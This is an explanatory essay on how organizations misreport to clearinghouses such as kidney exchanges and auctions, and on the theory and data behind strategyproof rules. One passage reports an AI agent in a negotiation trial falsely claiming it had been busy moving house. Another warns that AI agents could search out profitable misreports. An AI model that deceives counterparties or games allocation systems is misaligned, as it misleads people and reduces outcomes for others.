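# Strategic misreporting to shared allocation systems when AI agents represent competing organizations

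## What a clearinghouse does and how an organization can misreport to it

A clearinghouse is a central system that collects reports from participants and uses them to compute an allocation. Hospitals send lists of patients and donors to kidney exchange programs, telecom firms send bids to spectrum auctions, and governments declare figures that affect international quotas. A participant usually knows more about its own assets and needs than the clearinghouse does, and it cares more about its own share than about the total. It may therefore gain by misreporting, which means leaving out something it knows or stating something it knows is false. Economists have studied this problem among human organizations for decades, but AI agents can now do the reporting too. An AI agent here means software that decides what to report or bid for a principal, which is the hospital, firm or state it represents.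 The term covers anything from a simple bidding program to a language model.

A clearinghouse collects reports from participants, applies a fixed rule to them, and produces an allocation. The market for new American doctors has worked this way since the early 1950s. Roth (2012), in *The Theory and Practice of Market Design*, describes how hospitals ranked the students they had interviewed, students ranked the hospitals, and card-sorting machines matched students to hospitals. Computers have since replaced the card sorters, but a correct computation on false reports still gives a bad allocation. Anyone who sets up a clearinghouse therefore has to ask, as Roth does, whether participants will want to report truthfully.

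### Kidney exchange, and two hospitals with four pairs

A healthy person can live with one kidney, so people with kidney disease often have a relative or friend who is willing to donate. Often the donor's blood or tissue type rules out the transplant, making the two an incompatible patient-donor pair. In Roth's example, one pair has a donor with blood type A and a patient with type B, and another pair has the reverse. If the donors swap patients, both transplants can go ahead. This exchange is called a cycle. *A Comprehensive Review of Strategies to Advance Kidney Exchange Programs* describes longer cycles, in which each donor gives to the next pair's patient and the last donor gives to the first pair's patient. US law forbids payment for kidneys and makes promises of a future kidney hard to enforce, so surgeons perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time. Two pairs need four operating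 rooms and four surgical teams, and three pairs need six of each, so programs limit the length of cycles.

A chain avoids this limit. It starts with a donor who has no particular patient in mind. That donor gives to the patient in one pair, whose own donor then gives to the patient in the next pair, and so on. Every pair receives a kidney before it gives one, so the operations can take place on different days. Roth (2026) recalls in *The first non-simultaneous kidney exchange chain, and the APKD's 20th anniversary* that the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation ran the first chain of this kind. The chain had produced ten transplants by the time a medical journal described it in 2009.

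A problem arises when the pairs belong to different hospitals. *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2014) gives a small example. Hospital A has two pairs, A1 and A2, which can swap with each other. Hospital B has two pairs, B1 and B2, which cannot. A1, B1 and B2 can form a three-way cycle, but A2 can exchange only with A1. Because A1 can take part in only one exchange, either A's internal swap goes ahead, giving two transplants, or the three-way cycle does, giving three. Suppose that the clearinghouse always chooses the option with more transplants, and that a hospital can still match any leftover pairs internally.

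| What hospital A reports | What happens | A's patients | B's patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | The clearinghouse runs the three-way cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither pair | A swaps its two pairs at home | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A2 only | The clearinghouse finds no match, and A swaps at home | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Hospital A loses a transplant for one of its own patients if it reports both pairs. It does just as well by hiding A1 alone as by hiding both.

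Three terms help describe the problem. An allocation is efficient if it creates the largest total value, which here means the most transplants, as the three-way cycle does. An allocation is individually rational if it gives each participant at least what it could get alone. The cycle is not individually rational, because A gets one transplant and could have had two; only A's internal swap meets this condition. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Always picking the largest total is not strategyproof, since A gains a transplant by withholding information. *Game theoretical analysis of Kidney Exchange Programs* (2019) applies these terms to regions and countries as well as hospitals.

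A strategyproof rule for this case is easy to write. Ashlagi and Roth mention one that carries out only swaps within a single hospital. Under that rule A has no reason to hide pairs, but B's patients get nothing and there is little point in having a clearinghouse. Roth and two colleagues proved in 2007 that no rule can have all three properties in every pool of pairs.

The example assumes that a hospital counts only its own patients, which Ashlagi and Roth present as an approximation. It seems to me a fair approximation of how a surgeon would think when they have to explain to A2's patient why the hospital gave up a transplant it could have done itself.

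Transplant centers can also have an incentive to hold pairs back from a national program. In the simulations of *Designing a kidney exchange program in Germany*, centers sometimes did better by not participating fully, and the total number of transplants fell.

### Rules that make the truth safe

An auction is also a clearinghouse, which takes in bids and sets a winner and a price. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction the highest bidder pays its own bid, so bidders "shade", or bid less than the item is worth to them. Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* uses the example of a concert ticket worth $100 to the bidder. If the best rival bid is $70, the ideal bid is $70.01, but the bidder has to guess that. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey proposed that the highest bidder should pay only the second-highest bid. Under this rule a bid of $100 wins the ticket for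 $70, and no other bid does better. Bidding $60 loses a ticket that the bidder would have bought for $70. Bidding $500 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $100 and $500, and then the bidder pays more than the ticket is worth to them.

*Auction Research Evolving* (Milgrom, 2020) states formally that bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy in Vickrey's model, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do. The second-price auction is therefore strategyproof, but the model covers only a single item and bidders who know what it is worth to them. It does not cover a firm that wants ten licenses.

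Where money does not decide who gets what, as with school places or hospital residencies, many clearinghouses use deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. One side applies to the other, for example students to schools. Each school holds on to its best applicants so far, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. Acceptances become final only when the applications stop. Roth explains that students can safely submit their true rankings because a student whose first choice rejects her has the same chance at her second choice as if she had listed it first.

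The side that receives the proposals has no such protection. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012) shows this with an example in which four hospital departments propose to four medical students. Student 4 wants dermatology most, then pediatrics, oncology and surgery. If everyone is truthful, oncology and surgery both propose to her. She rejects surgery, which then proposes to student 3, and she ends up with oncology, her third choice.

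Now suppose she submits a list with surgery above oncology. She rejects oncology, which then proposes to student 1, who drops dermatology for it. Dermatology then proposes to student 2, who drops pediatrics. Pediatrics proposes to student 1, who rejects it, and then to student 4, who ends up with her second choice.

To plan this, she would have to know everyone else's ranking. The Academy argues that in large markets, where participants know little about each other, there may be little room for such manipulation, and it cites simulations in which very few participants could gain from it. This protection depends partly on participants not knowing each other's rankings, so an AI agent with good data about the others could weaken it.

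### Four kinds of misreport

Hospital A misreported by withholding, which means leaving assets out of a report. Pairs can also be missing for reasons that aren't strategic. Ashlagi and Roth mention compatibility tests that differ between hospitals, the bureaucracy of registering pairs with several programs, and the cost of testing a donor, which a hospital may have trouble recovering. The clearinghouse's records don't show whether a pair is missing for one of these reasons or because the hospital withheld it for its own benefit.

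An organization can also understate its demand, most simply by shading its bid, which means bidding less than the item is worth to it. When many units are for sale, a bidder may practice demand reduction, bidding for fewer units than it wants in order to lower the price of those it wins. In matching without money, a participant can understate its demand by leaving acceptable options off its list. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that an applicant with little information about the others cannot gain by reversing the order of two employers, but may gain by pretending that some acceptable employers are unacceptable. Student 4's trick fits this category loosely, since she understated how much she wanted oncology.

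An organization can gain by overstating need where the rule gives priority to the most urgent cases. The US system for donor hearts sorts patients into six tiers, based partly on which device is supporting the heart. A clinician can therefore raise a patient's priority by choosing a different device, which Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) call the "device game" in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*. Waiting time also counts, which gives centers a reason to list patients earlier than their condition warrants. This is a harder case than hospital A's, because every entry in the record may be true. The patient has the device but is less urgent than it suggests, so an inspector would have to judge the treatment itself.

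The remaining kind of misreporting is misdescribing quality, for example by reporting a patient's or donor's blood tests inaccurately. In the early years of kidney exchange, hospitals had some choice about what test information to report and how accurately. Ashlagi and Roth write that more standard testing, sometimes at a central facility, has reduced that choice. Withholding is harder to fix, because a laboratory cannot test a pair that the hospital never reported.

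### Three roles for AI

AI can run the clearinghouse, report to it for a principal, or advise the people who report. These roles are at very different stages.

Software already runs clearinghouses. The US national pilot program for kidney exchange, which began matching in 2010, used an algorithm that computer scientists had designed for large pools. The National Kidney Registry, a private US clearinghouse, facilitated 1,744 transplants in 2024, though not all were paired exchanges. EURO-KEP's *European Kidney Paired Exchange Programme* (2025) sets out plans for a matching platform and pilot exchanges between European countries. Such matching software is AI only in a broad sense. It considers only the pairs that hospitals have entered and searches for the best set of exchanges among them. Using machine learning to design the allocation policy itself, with the participants' incentives built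 in, is still a research agenda, as Anagnostides and colleagues present it.

Simple programs have long reported for principals. On eBay, a buyer enters a private maximum, and the site raises the bid just enough to stay ahead of rivals. Autobidders place advertising bids for firms, based on a goal and a budget that the firm sets. Language-model agents are mostly still in trials. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which 69 employees let the company's Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents used short interviews to learn what people wanted, then negotiated without human sign-off and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

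This was haggling between colleagues, with no central rule and little at stake, so it is weak evidence of how agents would report to a clearinghouse. Still, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, one agent falsely wrote that it had been busy moving into a new place. Nobody had an obvious reason to want that lie, and it fits none of the four kinds above, which all assume that somebody hopes to gain. In parallel runs of the same market, people represented by a weaker model got worse prices and did not notice, so a principal could easily miss a false statement too.

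Other trials come closer to a clearinghouse. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) had language models submit rankings to deferred acceptance and other matching rules. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) put them in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both make offers, and *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides an open-source environment for studying agents that search and transact for users. AI agents do not yet decide which pairs a hospital enters or what a government declares, and outside bodies do not yet control which agents organizations may send. Madmon and Tennenholtz propose such control in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, because each organization's choice of model, instructions and tools affects how well the others' agents do.

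Advice is the least developed role for AI, although advice already affects what reaches a clearinghouse. Ashlagi and Roth point out that patients who need a transplant get most of their advice from surgeons associated with hospitals, so the adviser often works for an organization with a stake in the result. Roth (2026), in *HHS Announces Winners of the 2026 Prize Challenge*, lists several newer tools that advise donors and patients directly and won US government prizes in August 2026, including a decision aid for potential donors and a service that offers "best-fit routing" to donors and their recipients. Such tools need not use AI, but a language model could do the same job. Its advice on where to register could decide which clearinghouse receives a pair, or whether any does, even though the model would not file any report itself.

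## Theory: why full disclosure and the largest total cannot both be guaranteed

Ideally, a kidney clearinghouse would arrange as many transplants as possible, and no hospital would ever lose by reporting all its patient-donor pairs. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver proved in unpublished work from 2007 that no rule can always achieve both, even when the only exchanges allowed are swaps between two pairs.

### Seven pairs in a line

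Ashlagi and Roth print the proof. Seven incompatible pairs stand in a line, and each can swap only with its immediate neighbours. Hospital A owns pairs 2, 3, 4 and 7, and hospital B owns pairs 1, 5 and 6:

1 (B) – 2 (A) – 3 (A) – 4 (A) – 5 (B) – 6 (B) – 7 (A)

Seven is an odd number, so the clearinghouse can arrange at most three swaps, which leave one pair out. A rule that always finds the largest total must leave out pair 1, 3, 5 or 7. If it leaves out pair 4, for instance, three pairs remain on each side, and three pairs cannot all find partners. If it leaves out pair 3, two pairs remain on one side and four on the other, and all six pairs get transplants.

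Suppose the clearinghouse leaves out pair 3 or pair 7. Both belong to A, so A gets three transplants. If A instead hides pairs 2 and 3, the clearinghouse has only pair 1, which has no neighbour, and a line running from 4 to 7. The largest total is now two swaps, 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, so both of A's reported pairs get transplants. A then swaps 2 and 3 internally, and all four of its patients get transplants.

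If the rule leaves out 1 or 5 instead, B gets only two transplants. B can hide pairs 5 and 6. The clearinghouse then swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, B swaps its hidden pairs at home, and all three of its patients get a kidney. Whichever pair the rule leaves out, the hospital that owns it can gain a transplant by hiding two of its own pairs. *Mix and Match* (Ashlagi, Fischer and colleagues, 2015) uses the same example with the line numbered from the other end and reaches the same result.

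In this example, a lie by one hospital doesn't change the total of six transplants. It only moves the loss to the other hospital. But if both hospitals hide pairs at once, the clearinghouse receives only pairs 1, 4 and 7, which cannot swap with each other, and the total falls to four.

The conflict here is between the largest total and strategyproofness. Every allocation with the largest total is individually rational, because it treats at least two of each hospital's patients, and each hospital could treat only two alone. A strategyproof rule must also be individually rational, because otherwise a hospital could gain by reporting nothing.

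### What it costs to guarantee each hospital its own transplants

A clearinghouse could make only the weaker guarantee of individual rationality. With two-way swaps, this guarantee does not reduce the total number of transplants. The clearinghouse can start from the swaps each hospital could do internally and then increase the total step by step, changing partners where necessary but never dropping a matched patient, until it reaches the maximum.

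Longer exchanges change this, as the earlier example with two transplants against three showed. Ashlagi and Roth show that if an exchange may include up to k pairs, and k is at least 3, the guarantee can reduce the total to 1/(k−1) of the largest possible, but no further.

For k = 3, a hospital might have three pairs that can form a three-way exchange among themselves. Two of them could instead each join a different three-way exchange with two pairs from elsewhere. Those two exchanges would produce six transplants, but the hospital would get only two of them. To give the hospital the three it could have had alone, the clearinghouse must run the internal exchange, which uses the pairs that the other two exchanges need. The total is then three, half the maximum. With exchanges of up to four pairs, the same construction gives four transplants when the maximum is twelve.

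The loss cannot be worse than this because every exchange in the largest allocation must share a pair with the chosen allocation. If one did not, the clearinghouse could add it.

In a large and fairly typical pool, the expected loss is much smaller because of blood types. A type O patient can receive a kidney only from a type O donor, while a type O donor can give to anyone with a compatible tissue type. A type O patient with a type A donor therefore always needs an exchange. The reverse pair, a type A patient with a type O donor, enters the pool only when their tissue types clash, which happens for roughly 11 percent of random patients and donors. In Ashlagi and Roth's model, pairs of the first kind, which are hard to match, outnumber the easily matched reverse pairs by about nine to one.

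Most of the hard-to-match pairs will go without a kidney whatever the clearinghouse does, so it has a lot of freedom in choosing which ones to help. It can give priority to pairs that their own hospitals could have matched and fill the remaining places with others, which hardly changes the number of transplants.

The small loss that remains comes mainly from the rare pairs with a type AB patient and a type O donor. The largest allocation uses each of these pairs in a three-way exchange. The guarantee may instead require a two-way swap with a pair that has a type O patient and a type AB donor, which produces one fewer transplant. Ashlagi and Roth estimate this loss at about 1 percent. They see little reason to regret it, because no type O patient with a type AB donor would get a kidney if the clearinghouse only maximized the total.

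They also simulated pools with exchanges of up to three pairs and an average of ten pairs per hospital. With 2 hospitals, there were an average of 6.91 transplants under the guarantee, and the largest possible total averaged 7.07. With 16 hospitals, the averages were 88.08 and 88.81. The difference was less than one transplant at every size they report.

Omitting the guarantee could reduce the total far more. When all 16 hospitals withheld what they could match internally, the total fell to 76.89 transplants, including those done internally. On these figures, a clearinghouse that omits the guarantee to gain 0.73 of a transplant risks losing about eleven.

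The proof for large pools assumes that no hospital is too big. Roughly, for each type of hard-to-match pair, a hospital's internal exchanges must on average use no more of those pairs than the hospital has easy-to-match pairs of the opposite type. In the simulations, hospitals with as many as 70 pairs met this condition. In the two large US programs that Ashlagi and Roth checked, no hospital had entered more than 10 pairs in a month. A very large hospital would have little need for a clearinghouse because it could find nearly all the good exchanges by itself.

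A more serious worry is that real pools differ from the model. They contain many highly sensitized patients, whose antibodies rule out most donors, so compatible exchanges are much rarer than the theorem assumes. This is partly because some hospitals withhold their easy-to-match pairs and send the clearinghouse the harder ones. The simulations use realistic blood and tissue types, but they include the pairs that hospitals now withhold.

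Individual rationality also does not make it safe to report everything. Suppose a hospital has one easy pair (patient A, donor O) and two hard pairs (patient O, donor A), and the easy pair could swap with either hard pair. If the hospital reports all three pairs, and the clearinghouse guarantees a kidney to one O patient and gives the other a 40 percent chance in a draw, the hospital expects 2.4 transplants.

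Suppose instead the hospital holds the easy pair in reserve and enters both O patients in the draw, again with a 40 percent chance each. If one wins, the easy pair can swap with the other and all three patients get a kidney. If neither wins, the hospital can still do one swap at home. The easy pair's own patient goes without a kidney only if both win. The hospital now expects 2.48 transplants. Holding back increases the hospital's expected transplants whenever the chance in the draw is below one half, as it normally is for these patients. Ashlagi and Roth propose a bonus for hospitals that contribute easy pairs, which makes full reporting nearly the best choice in large pools.

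### Mix and Match

Ashlagi, Fischer and colleagues took another route. They kept strategyproofness in every pool, however unusual, and asked how many transplants a clearinghouse could still promise. Their mechanism, Mix and Match, uses only two-way swaps and works as follows:

1. The clearinghouse flips a coin for each hospital and puts it in group 1 or group 2.
2. It rules out every swap between two different hospitals in the same group. Swaps inside a hospital remain possible.
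3. It considers only the allocations in which every hospital has as many internal swaps as it could have made alone.
4. It picks the largest of these. If several are equally large, it follows a fixed order of priority among hospitals, starting with group 1.

In the line of seven pairs, A and B are placed in different groups half of the time. When they are, B's only possible internal swap, 5 with 6, must go ahead. A must also have one internal swap, and choosing 3 with 4 allows 1 to swap with 2. That makes six transplants, three of them for A, with pair 7 left out. If A hides pairs 2 and 3 as before, the clearinghouse must still swap 5 with 6, so pairs 4 and 7 have nobody to swap with, and A gets two transplants instead of three.

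When both hospitals are placed in the same group, each gets only its internal swap, for a total of four transplants. The average is therefore five, out of a possible six.

With two hospitals, the clearinghouse could skip the coin toss and always put them in opposite groups. With three or more, it cannot simply allow all swaps, even though the groups look wasteful. Ashlagi, Fischer and colleagues give a ten-pair example in which allowing all swaps lets a hospital gain two transplants by hiding two pairs.

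Comparing the outcome when a hospital reports honestly with the outcome when it hides pairs shows why the groups help. Swaps from the two outcomes can form a path in which they alternate. If the path leaves the cheating hospital on a swap from the dishonest outcome, the hospital gains a transplant there. When the path passes through any other hospital, it arrives on a swap from one outcome and leaves on a swap from the other, because both outcomes contain the maximum number of internal swaps in that hospital. The path must switch groups each time it moves between hospitals, so it can return to the cheating hospital only after an even number of moves. It must then return on a swap from the honest outcome, and the hospital loses a transplant it would have had. Without groups, the path could pass through two other hospitals and return after three moves, with a gain at both ends.

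Mix and Match guarantees at least half of the largest total on average over the coin flips. It loses transplants in two ways. An internal swap can displace two swaps with other hospitals, and the coins rule out about half of the swaps between hospitals. These losses don't multiply, because each displaced swap would have been allowed only half of the time. Together, the two displaced swaps would have added one swap on average, the same as the internal swap that replaced them.

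The mechanism sometimes makes only half as many swaps as possible. Suppose four pairs are arranged in a line, and each can swap only with a pair next to it. If the middle two belong to one hospital and the outer two to another, the mechanism always makes the one swap in the middle, although two swaps were possible.

The line of seven also shows that no strategyproof rule without chance can guarantee more than half of the largest total. Given the full line, any such rule leaves A with at most three transplants or B with at most two. Suppose A gets at most three. When the clearinghouse receives only 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, it cannot tell whether A is hiding 2 and 3 or never had them. If it treated both 4 and 7, A would gain by hiding 2 and 3. So it can make only one swap where two were possible, even if A is honest and has only two pairs. The same argument works for B if B gets at most two.

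A rule that uses chance can do a little better on this example. At most six of the seven pairs get a kidney, so on average either A gets no more than 3.5 transplants or B gets no more than 2.5. Suppose A gets no more than 3.5. If A hides pairs and does two transplants at home, the clearinghouse must give it no more than 1.5 on average, or A would gain by hiding. Within that limit, the rule can at best make both swaps three quarters of the time and swap only B's own pairs, 5 and 6, the rest of the time. That averages 1.75 swaps out of 2, so the ceiling is seven eighths. The conference version of *Mix and Match* (Ashlagi, Kash and colleagues, 2010) put the ceiling at three quarters, which the journal version corrects.

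Nobody seems to have closed the gap between one half and seven eighths for pools with many hospitals. *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (2024) still reports both numbers, and Anagnostides and colleagues cite the same guarantee of one half. For two hospitals, a known rule guarantees two thirds. For three or more, Ashlagi, Fischer and colleagues conjecture that no rule can guarantee a fixed share without using chance.

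Simulations suggest that a clearinghouse often would not want to use Mix and Match. With ten hospitals of ten pairs each, the largest possible total averaged 41.11 patients. An average of 37.94 patients got a kidney when hospitals withheld every pair they could match internally, compared with 33.17 under Mix and Match. The mechanism did worse than withholding in every simulated setting with four or more hospitals.

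Ashlagi, Fischer and colleagues warn against concluding that strategyproofness is undesirable, because hospitals would not necessarily settle on withholding all their internal matches. But I don't see how anyone could recommend a strategyproof rule to ten hospitals when they would treat fewer patients under it than by withholding those matches.

A simpler rule drops the groups and keeps only the guarantee on internal swaps. If hospitals reported everything, it came within about 5 percent of the largest total and beat withholding by about 3 percent in the ten-by-ten case. The rule is not strategyproof, but a given hospital would have gained by withholding its internal matches in only 3 percent of the simulated pools, against 24 percent under a rule that just maximizes the total. With thirty pairs per hospital, those shares rose to 22 and 72 percent.

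The coin flips can also make a hospital's results vary widely. *Low-Risk Mechanisms for the Kidney Exchange Game* (Efsandiari and Kortsarz, 2015) describes two hospitals whose pairs can swap only with each other's. If the coins put the hospitals in different groups, every patient gets a kidney, and if not, nobody does. The paper's mechanism repeatedly combines the results of separate runs, which keeps each hospital's average number of transplants the same but makes the number vary far less.

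They also offer a rule that uses no randomness and is "almost truthful": a hospital can gain at most 2⌈log₂ m⌉ transplants by hiding pairs, where m is the number of hospitals. They argue that such a small possible gain may not tempt anyone, because finding the right pairs to hide is hard and requires information about other hospitals' pairs. But with 16 hospitals the bound is eight transplants, which is a lot for a hospital that enters ten pairs a month. An AI agent that could easily search through possible reports would also remove part of this difficulty and weaken the argument.

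Chains make the problem harder because a hospital can hide pairs before the match and can also wait until a chain reaches one of its patients, then divert the next kidney to its own pool. *Incentive-Compatible Kidney Exchange in a Slightly Semi-Random Model* (Blum and Gölz, 2021) shows that in the worst case no rule can come close to the longest chain while keeping the gains from hiding small. The paper gets a positive result by adding a few random compatibilities between hospitals and comparing its rule with a less demanding benchmark, a chain that on average stays inside each hospital for a long stretch before moving on. The rule joins long stretches within each hospital, so hiding a pair mostly shortens the hospital's own part of the chain.

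### Hidden goods and hidden posts

Economists knew of the same problem long before kidney exchange. In a simple example, a farmer has 10 sacks of wheat, a weaver has 10 bolts of cloth, and each always spends half of their wealth on each good. At the price where supply equals demand, each ends up with half of everything reported, so the farmer gets 5 sacks and 5 bolts. If the farmer hides 4 sacks and reports only 6, wheat becomes scarcer in the market and its price rises. The farmer then gets 3 sacks and 5 bolts from the market. With the 4 hidden sacks, the farmer has 7 sacks and 5 bolts in all, which is 2 sacks more than before, and the weaver has 2 sacks fewer.

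Changing the market rule does not solve this problem. According to *Manipulation via Withholding* (Yi, 1991), Postlewaite proved in 1979 that withholding is a problem for every rule that is both individually rational (no participant ends up worse off than it would be alone) and Pareto-optimal (nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off). Postlewaite assumed that the owner gets back everything it hid. Thomson extended the result in 1987 to owners who recover only part, as when some of the hidden wheat spoils. Yi then showed that neither result requires individual rationality, so withholding is still a problem under a Pareto-optimal rule that makes some participants worse off for taking part.

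Hospitals can also manipulate a match by reporting fewer posts for new doctors than they have. Sönmez (1997), in *Manipulation via capacities in two-sided matching markets*, showed that the system then used to match American interns was open to this, and that no rule that always produces a stable match is immune. A match is stable if no hospital and doctor would both prefer each other to what the match gives them.

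This example shows how a hospital can gain by misreporting under deferred acceptance. City hospital has two posts and County has one. Three doctors apply. Ann prefers County to City, while Ben and Cora prefer City to County. City ranks Ann first, Cora second and Ben third, and would rather have Ann alone than Ben and Cora together. County ranks Ben first, Ann second and Cora third. If City reports both posts, all three doctors get their first choice, and City gets Ben and Cora.

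Now City reports only one post. It keeps Cora and rejects Ben, who applies to County. County takes Ben and drops Ann, who then applies to City. City takes Ann and drops Cora, whom County also turns down. City now has the doctor it wanted most. If it is allowed to hire outside the match, it can then offer Cora the hidden post.

The doctors can safely be truthful because they are the ones applying, but City can still lie about how many posts it has. Kojima and Pathak therefore treat underreported capacity as a separate problem from false preference lists.

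### Why assets are easier to hide than to invent

All of these models let participants hide real assets but not invent new ones. This assumption is reasonable for kidney exchange. In the model of Ashlagi, Kash and colleagues, only the hospital knows which pairs it has, but anyone can verify whether two reported pairs are compatible. A hospital can hide a pair by not reporting it, but to invent one it would need to supply blood samples and, if the clearinghouse matched the pair, a donor and a patient for surgery.

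The same difference appears with goods and jobs. A farmer who reports 14 sacks may have to deliver sacks that don't exist, and a hospital that reports three posts instead of two may have to employ a third doctor. If they report too little, they never have to deliver the unreported sacks or fill the unreported posts.

Inventing assets becomes easier when nobody has to deliver them. A trader might borrow goods for the day of the count and return them later, so an inspector would find every sack in place. These models also don't cover overstated need, as in the device game for donor hearts, because the patient really exists.

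## Transplant records: which patient-donor pairs hospitals keep for themselves

The theory predicts that hospitals will keep the pairs that are easy to match and send the hard ones to the clearinghouse. Researchers cannot confirm this from a clearinghouse's own files, which leave out every pair that a hospital kept. In *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019) instead examined the transplants hospitals carried out, regardless of who arranged them.

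The researchers started with federal records of every US kidney transplant from January 2008 to early December 2014. The paper's *Online Appendix* (2019) counts 4,377 exchange transplants among them. These records show which transplants were part of an exchange but not who arranged it, so the researchers also obtained records from the three largest clearinghouses. The National Kidney Registry supplied 1,193 transplants, the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation 100, and the national pilot program 107. None of the files included names, so the researchers linked them by blood type, sex, tissue type, date and hospital, and found a match for about 94 percent of the clearinghouses' transplants.

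A separate file from the National Kidney Registry lists every patient and donor that hospitals registered there between April 2012 and December 2014. One of the researchers, Itai Ashlagi, had written matching software for several clearinghouses and worked with the registry. He therefore knew details of its matching rules that an outsider would have to guess, but he was also studying organizations he had worked for.

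### Most exchanges stayed inside one hospital

In 62 percent of exchange transplants, the donor and patient had surgery at the same hospital and none of the three clearinghouses was involved. More than 100 hospitals did exchanges outside these clearinghouses. The National Kidney Registry, by far the largest clearinghouse, accounted for a third of exchange transplants in 2014.

Many hospitals reported to no clearinghouse, so the 62 percent does not measure how often hospitals withheld pairs. Only 41 percent of the hospitals that did exchanges had done any through the National Kidney Registry.

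Still, most internal exchanges took place at hospitals that used a clearinghouse. Between April 2012 and December 2014, US hospitals did about 465 internal exchange transplants a year. Hospitals that used none of the three clearinghouses did 78 of these, and hospitals that used at least one did the remaining five sixths.

### Following the type O kidneys

An internal swap does no harm if nobody else could have made better use of the two pairs. To judge that, one needs to know which pairs are scarce. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model that Roth, Sönmez and Ünver published in 2007, simplified here to blood types A and O. An "A–O pair" has a type A patient and a type O donor, and an "O–A pair" has the reverse. In a large pool with more O–A pairs than A–O pairs, the largest possible number of transplants is

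f(q) = 2a + s + 0u

Here q describes the pool, where a is the number of A–O pairs, s the number of pairs whose patient and donor share a blood type, and u the number of O–A pairs. A same-type pair can swap with another pair of its blood type, so each adds one transplant. An O–A pair can get a kidney only by swapping with an A–O pair, so each A–O pair adds two transplants, one for its own patient and one for an O patient who would otherwise not receive one.

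A pool with 10 A–O pairs, 40 O–A pairs, 6 A–A pairs and 4 O–O pairs can produce 30 transplants, 20 from exchanges between A–O and O–A pairs and 10 from the A–A and O–O pairs. An eleventh A–O pair raises the total to 32, but a forty-first O–A pair leaves it at 30 because 30 O–A pairs were already unmatched.

A submission's marginal product is the number of extra transplants it makes possible. Economists call the A–O pairs over-demanded and the O–A pairs under-demanded. With all four blood types, a pair is over-demanded if the donor's blood type is compatible with the patient's but different from it. Of the pairs hospitals registered with the National Kidney Registry, 14 percent were over-demanded and 42 percent were under-demanded.

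In the model, a large, efficient pool should give nearly all type O kidneys to type O patients, who can take no others, so type O kidneys going to other patients can indicate waste. At the National Kidney Registry, 6.5 percent of type O donors gave to a patient with another blood type, compared with 22.8 percent in internal swaps outside the three clearinghouses. The two smaller clearinghouses and the exchanges that hospitals arranged with each other fell in between, closer to the registry.

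Giving an O kidney to a patient with another blood type can be medically justified, because an O donor may be the only chance for a highly sensitized patient. This applied to about half of the registry's apparent waste of O kidneys, but almost none of the hospitals'. Donors in both groups were of similar age and weight, so hospitals were not getting noticeably better kidneys by matching pairs internally. The registry's patients had spent about two months longer on dialysis, where the average was about 32 months.

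Agarwal and colleagues estimate that roughly 250 transplants were lost this way over the seven years. In the internal swaps, 49.9 percent of donors and 40.2 percent of patients had type O blood, a gap of 9.7 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points at the registry. Applying the 9.2-point difference to the 2,719 internal transplants gives the estimate of 250, assuming that each misdirected O kidney means one fewer transplant.

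### Two transplants at home or 1.6 elsewhere

A hospital can waste O kidneys while doing its best for its own patients. Suppose it has two A–O pairs that can swap with each other. If it arranges the swap internally, it gets two transplants. The National Kidney Registry matched pairs like these about 80 percent of the time, so a hospital that submits both can expect 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 transplants. A hospital that cares only about its own patients will therefore keep the pairs.

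By the formula, two A–O pairs in a large pool make four transplants possible, which suggests that the hospital's choice deprives other patients of two. The simple model behind that formula assumes that every A–O pair finds a match, in which case the hospital would get two transplants from the clearinghouse and have no reason to hold back. The 4 therefore can't be compared with the 1.6, which relies on the 80 percent rate seen in practice, where doctors turn down some proposed donors and late blood tests rule out others.

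Agarwal and colleagues therefore built a more realistic model that simulates the registry day by day. Hospitals submit pairs, the software proposes exchanges, some proposals fail, and some patients leave without a kidney. The model fits the registry's records best when a fifth of proposals fail at each of two stages of review. In this model, an A–O pair whose patient is not highly sensitized adds 1.34 transplants instead of 2.

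| What the hospital does with two A–O pairs | Its own patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps them at home | 2 | 2 |
| Submits both, in the realistic model | 1.6 | about 2.7 |

The hospital gains 0.4 of a transplant by keeping the pairs, and patients elsewhere lose about 1.1. This loss is smaller than the simple model suggests, but the hospital still has an incentive to keep the pairs even though sharing them would produce more transplants overall.

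Hospitals have the opposite incentive with hard-to-match pairs. An under-demanded pair without a highly sensitized patient has about a 36 percent chance of a match at the registry, but it adds only about 0.05 transplants to the total because it mostly displaces another hard-to-match pair. The registry's rules rewarded hospitals well for submitting the pairs it had too many of, so Agarwal and colleagues want rewards to be based on marginal product instead.

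### What small pools cost

The paper's main estimate, that repairing the system could bring 30 to 63 percent more transplants, depends on the size of the pools. In the simulation, a pool as large as the National Kidney Registry's produces 0.51 transplants per donor. A pool the size of the largest single-hospital program, at Methodist Hospital in San Antonio, with an estimated 109 donors a year, produces 0.42. The median hospital, with about 9 donors a year, gets 0.16.

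Nobody had a record of how many donors each hospital had available, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated the number from each hospital's internal exchange transplants. A hospital that did about 1.4 of these a year must have had about 9 donors, if its pool resembled the registry's. In a pool of the registry's size, those donors would have produced about 4.6 transplants. Over 164 hospitals, the difference adds up to 500 transplants a year, which would have been a 63 percent increase on the roughly 800 exchange transplants US hospitals were doing each year at the time.

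The low estimate is 240 transplants, or 30 percent. It is close to the loss at the 96 hospitals that did not use the registry at all. (The paper's introduction gives 25 percent for the low end, but 240 is 30 percent of 800.)

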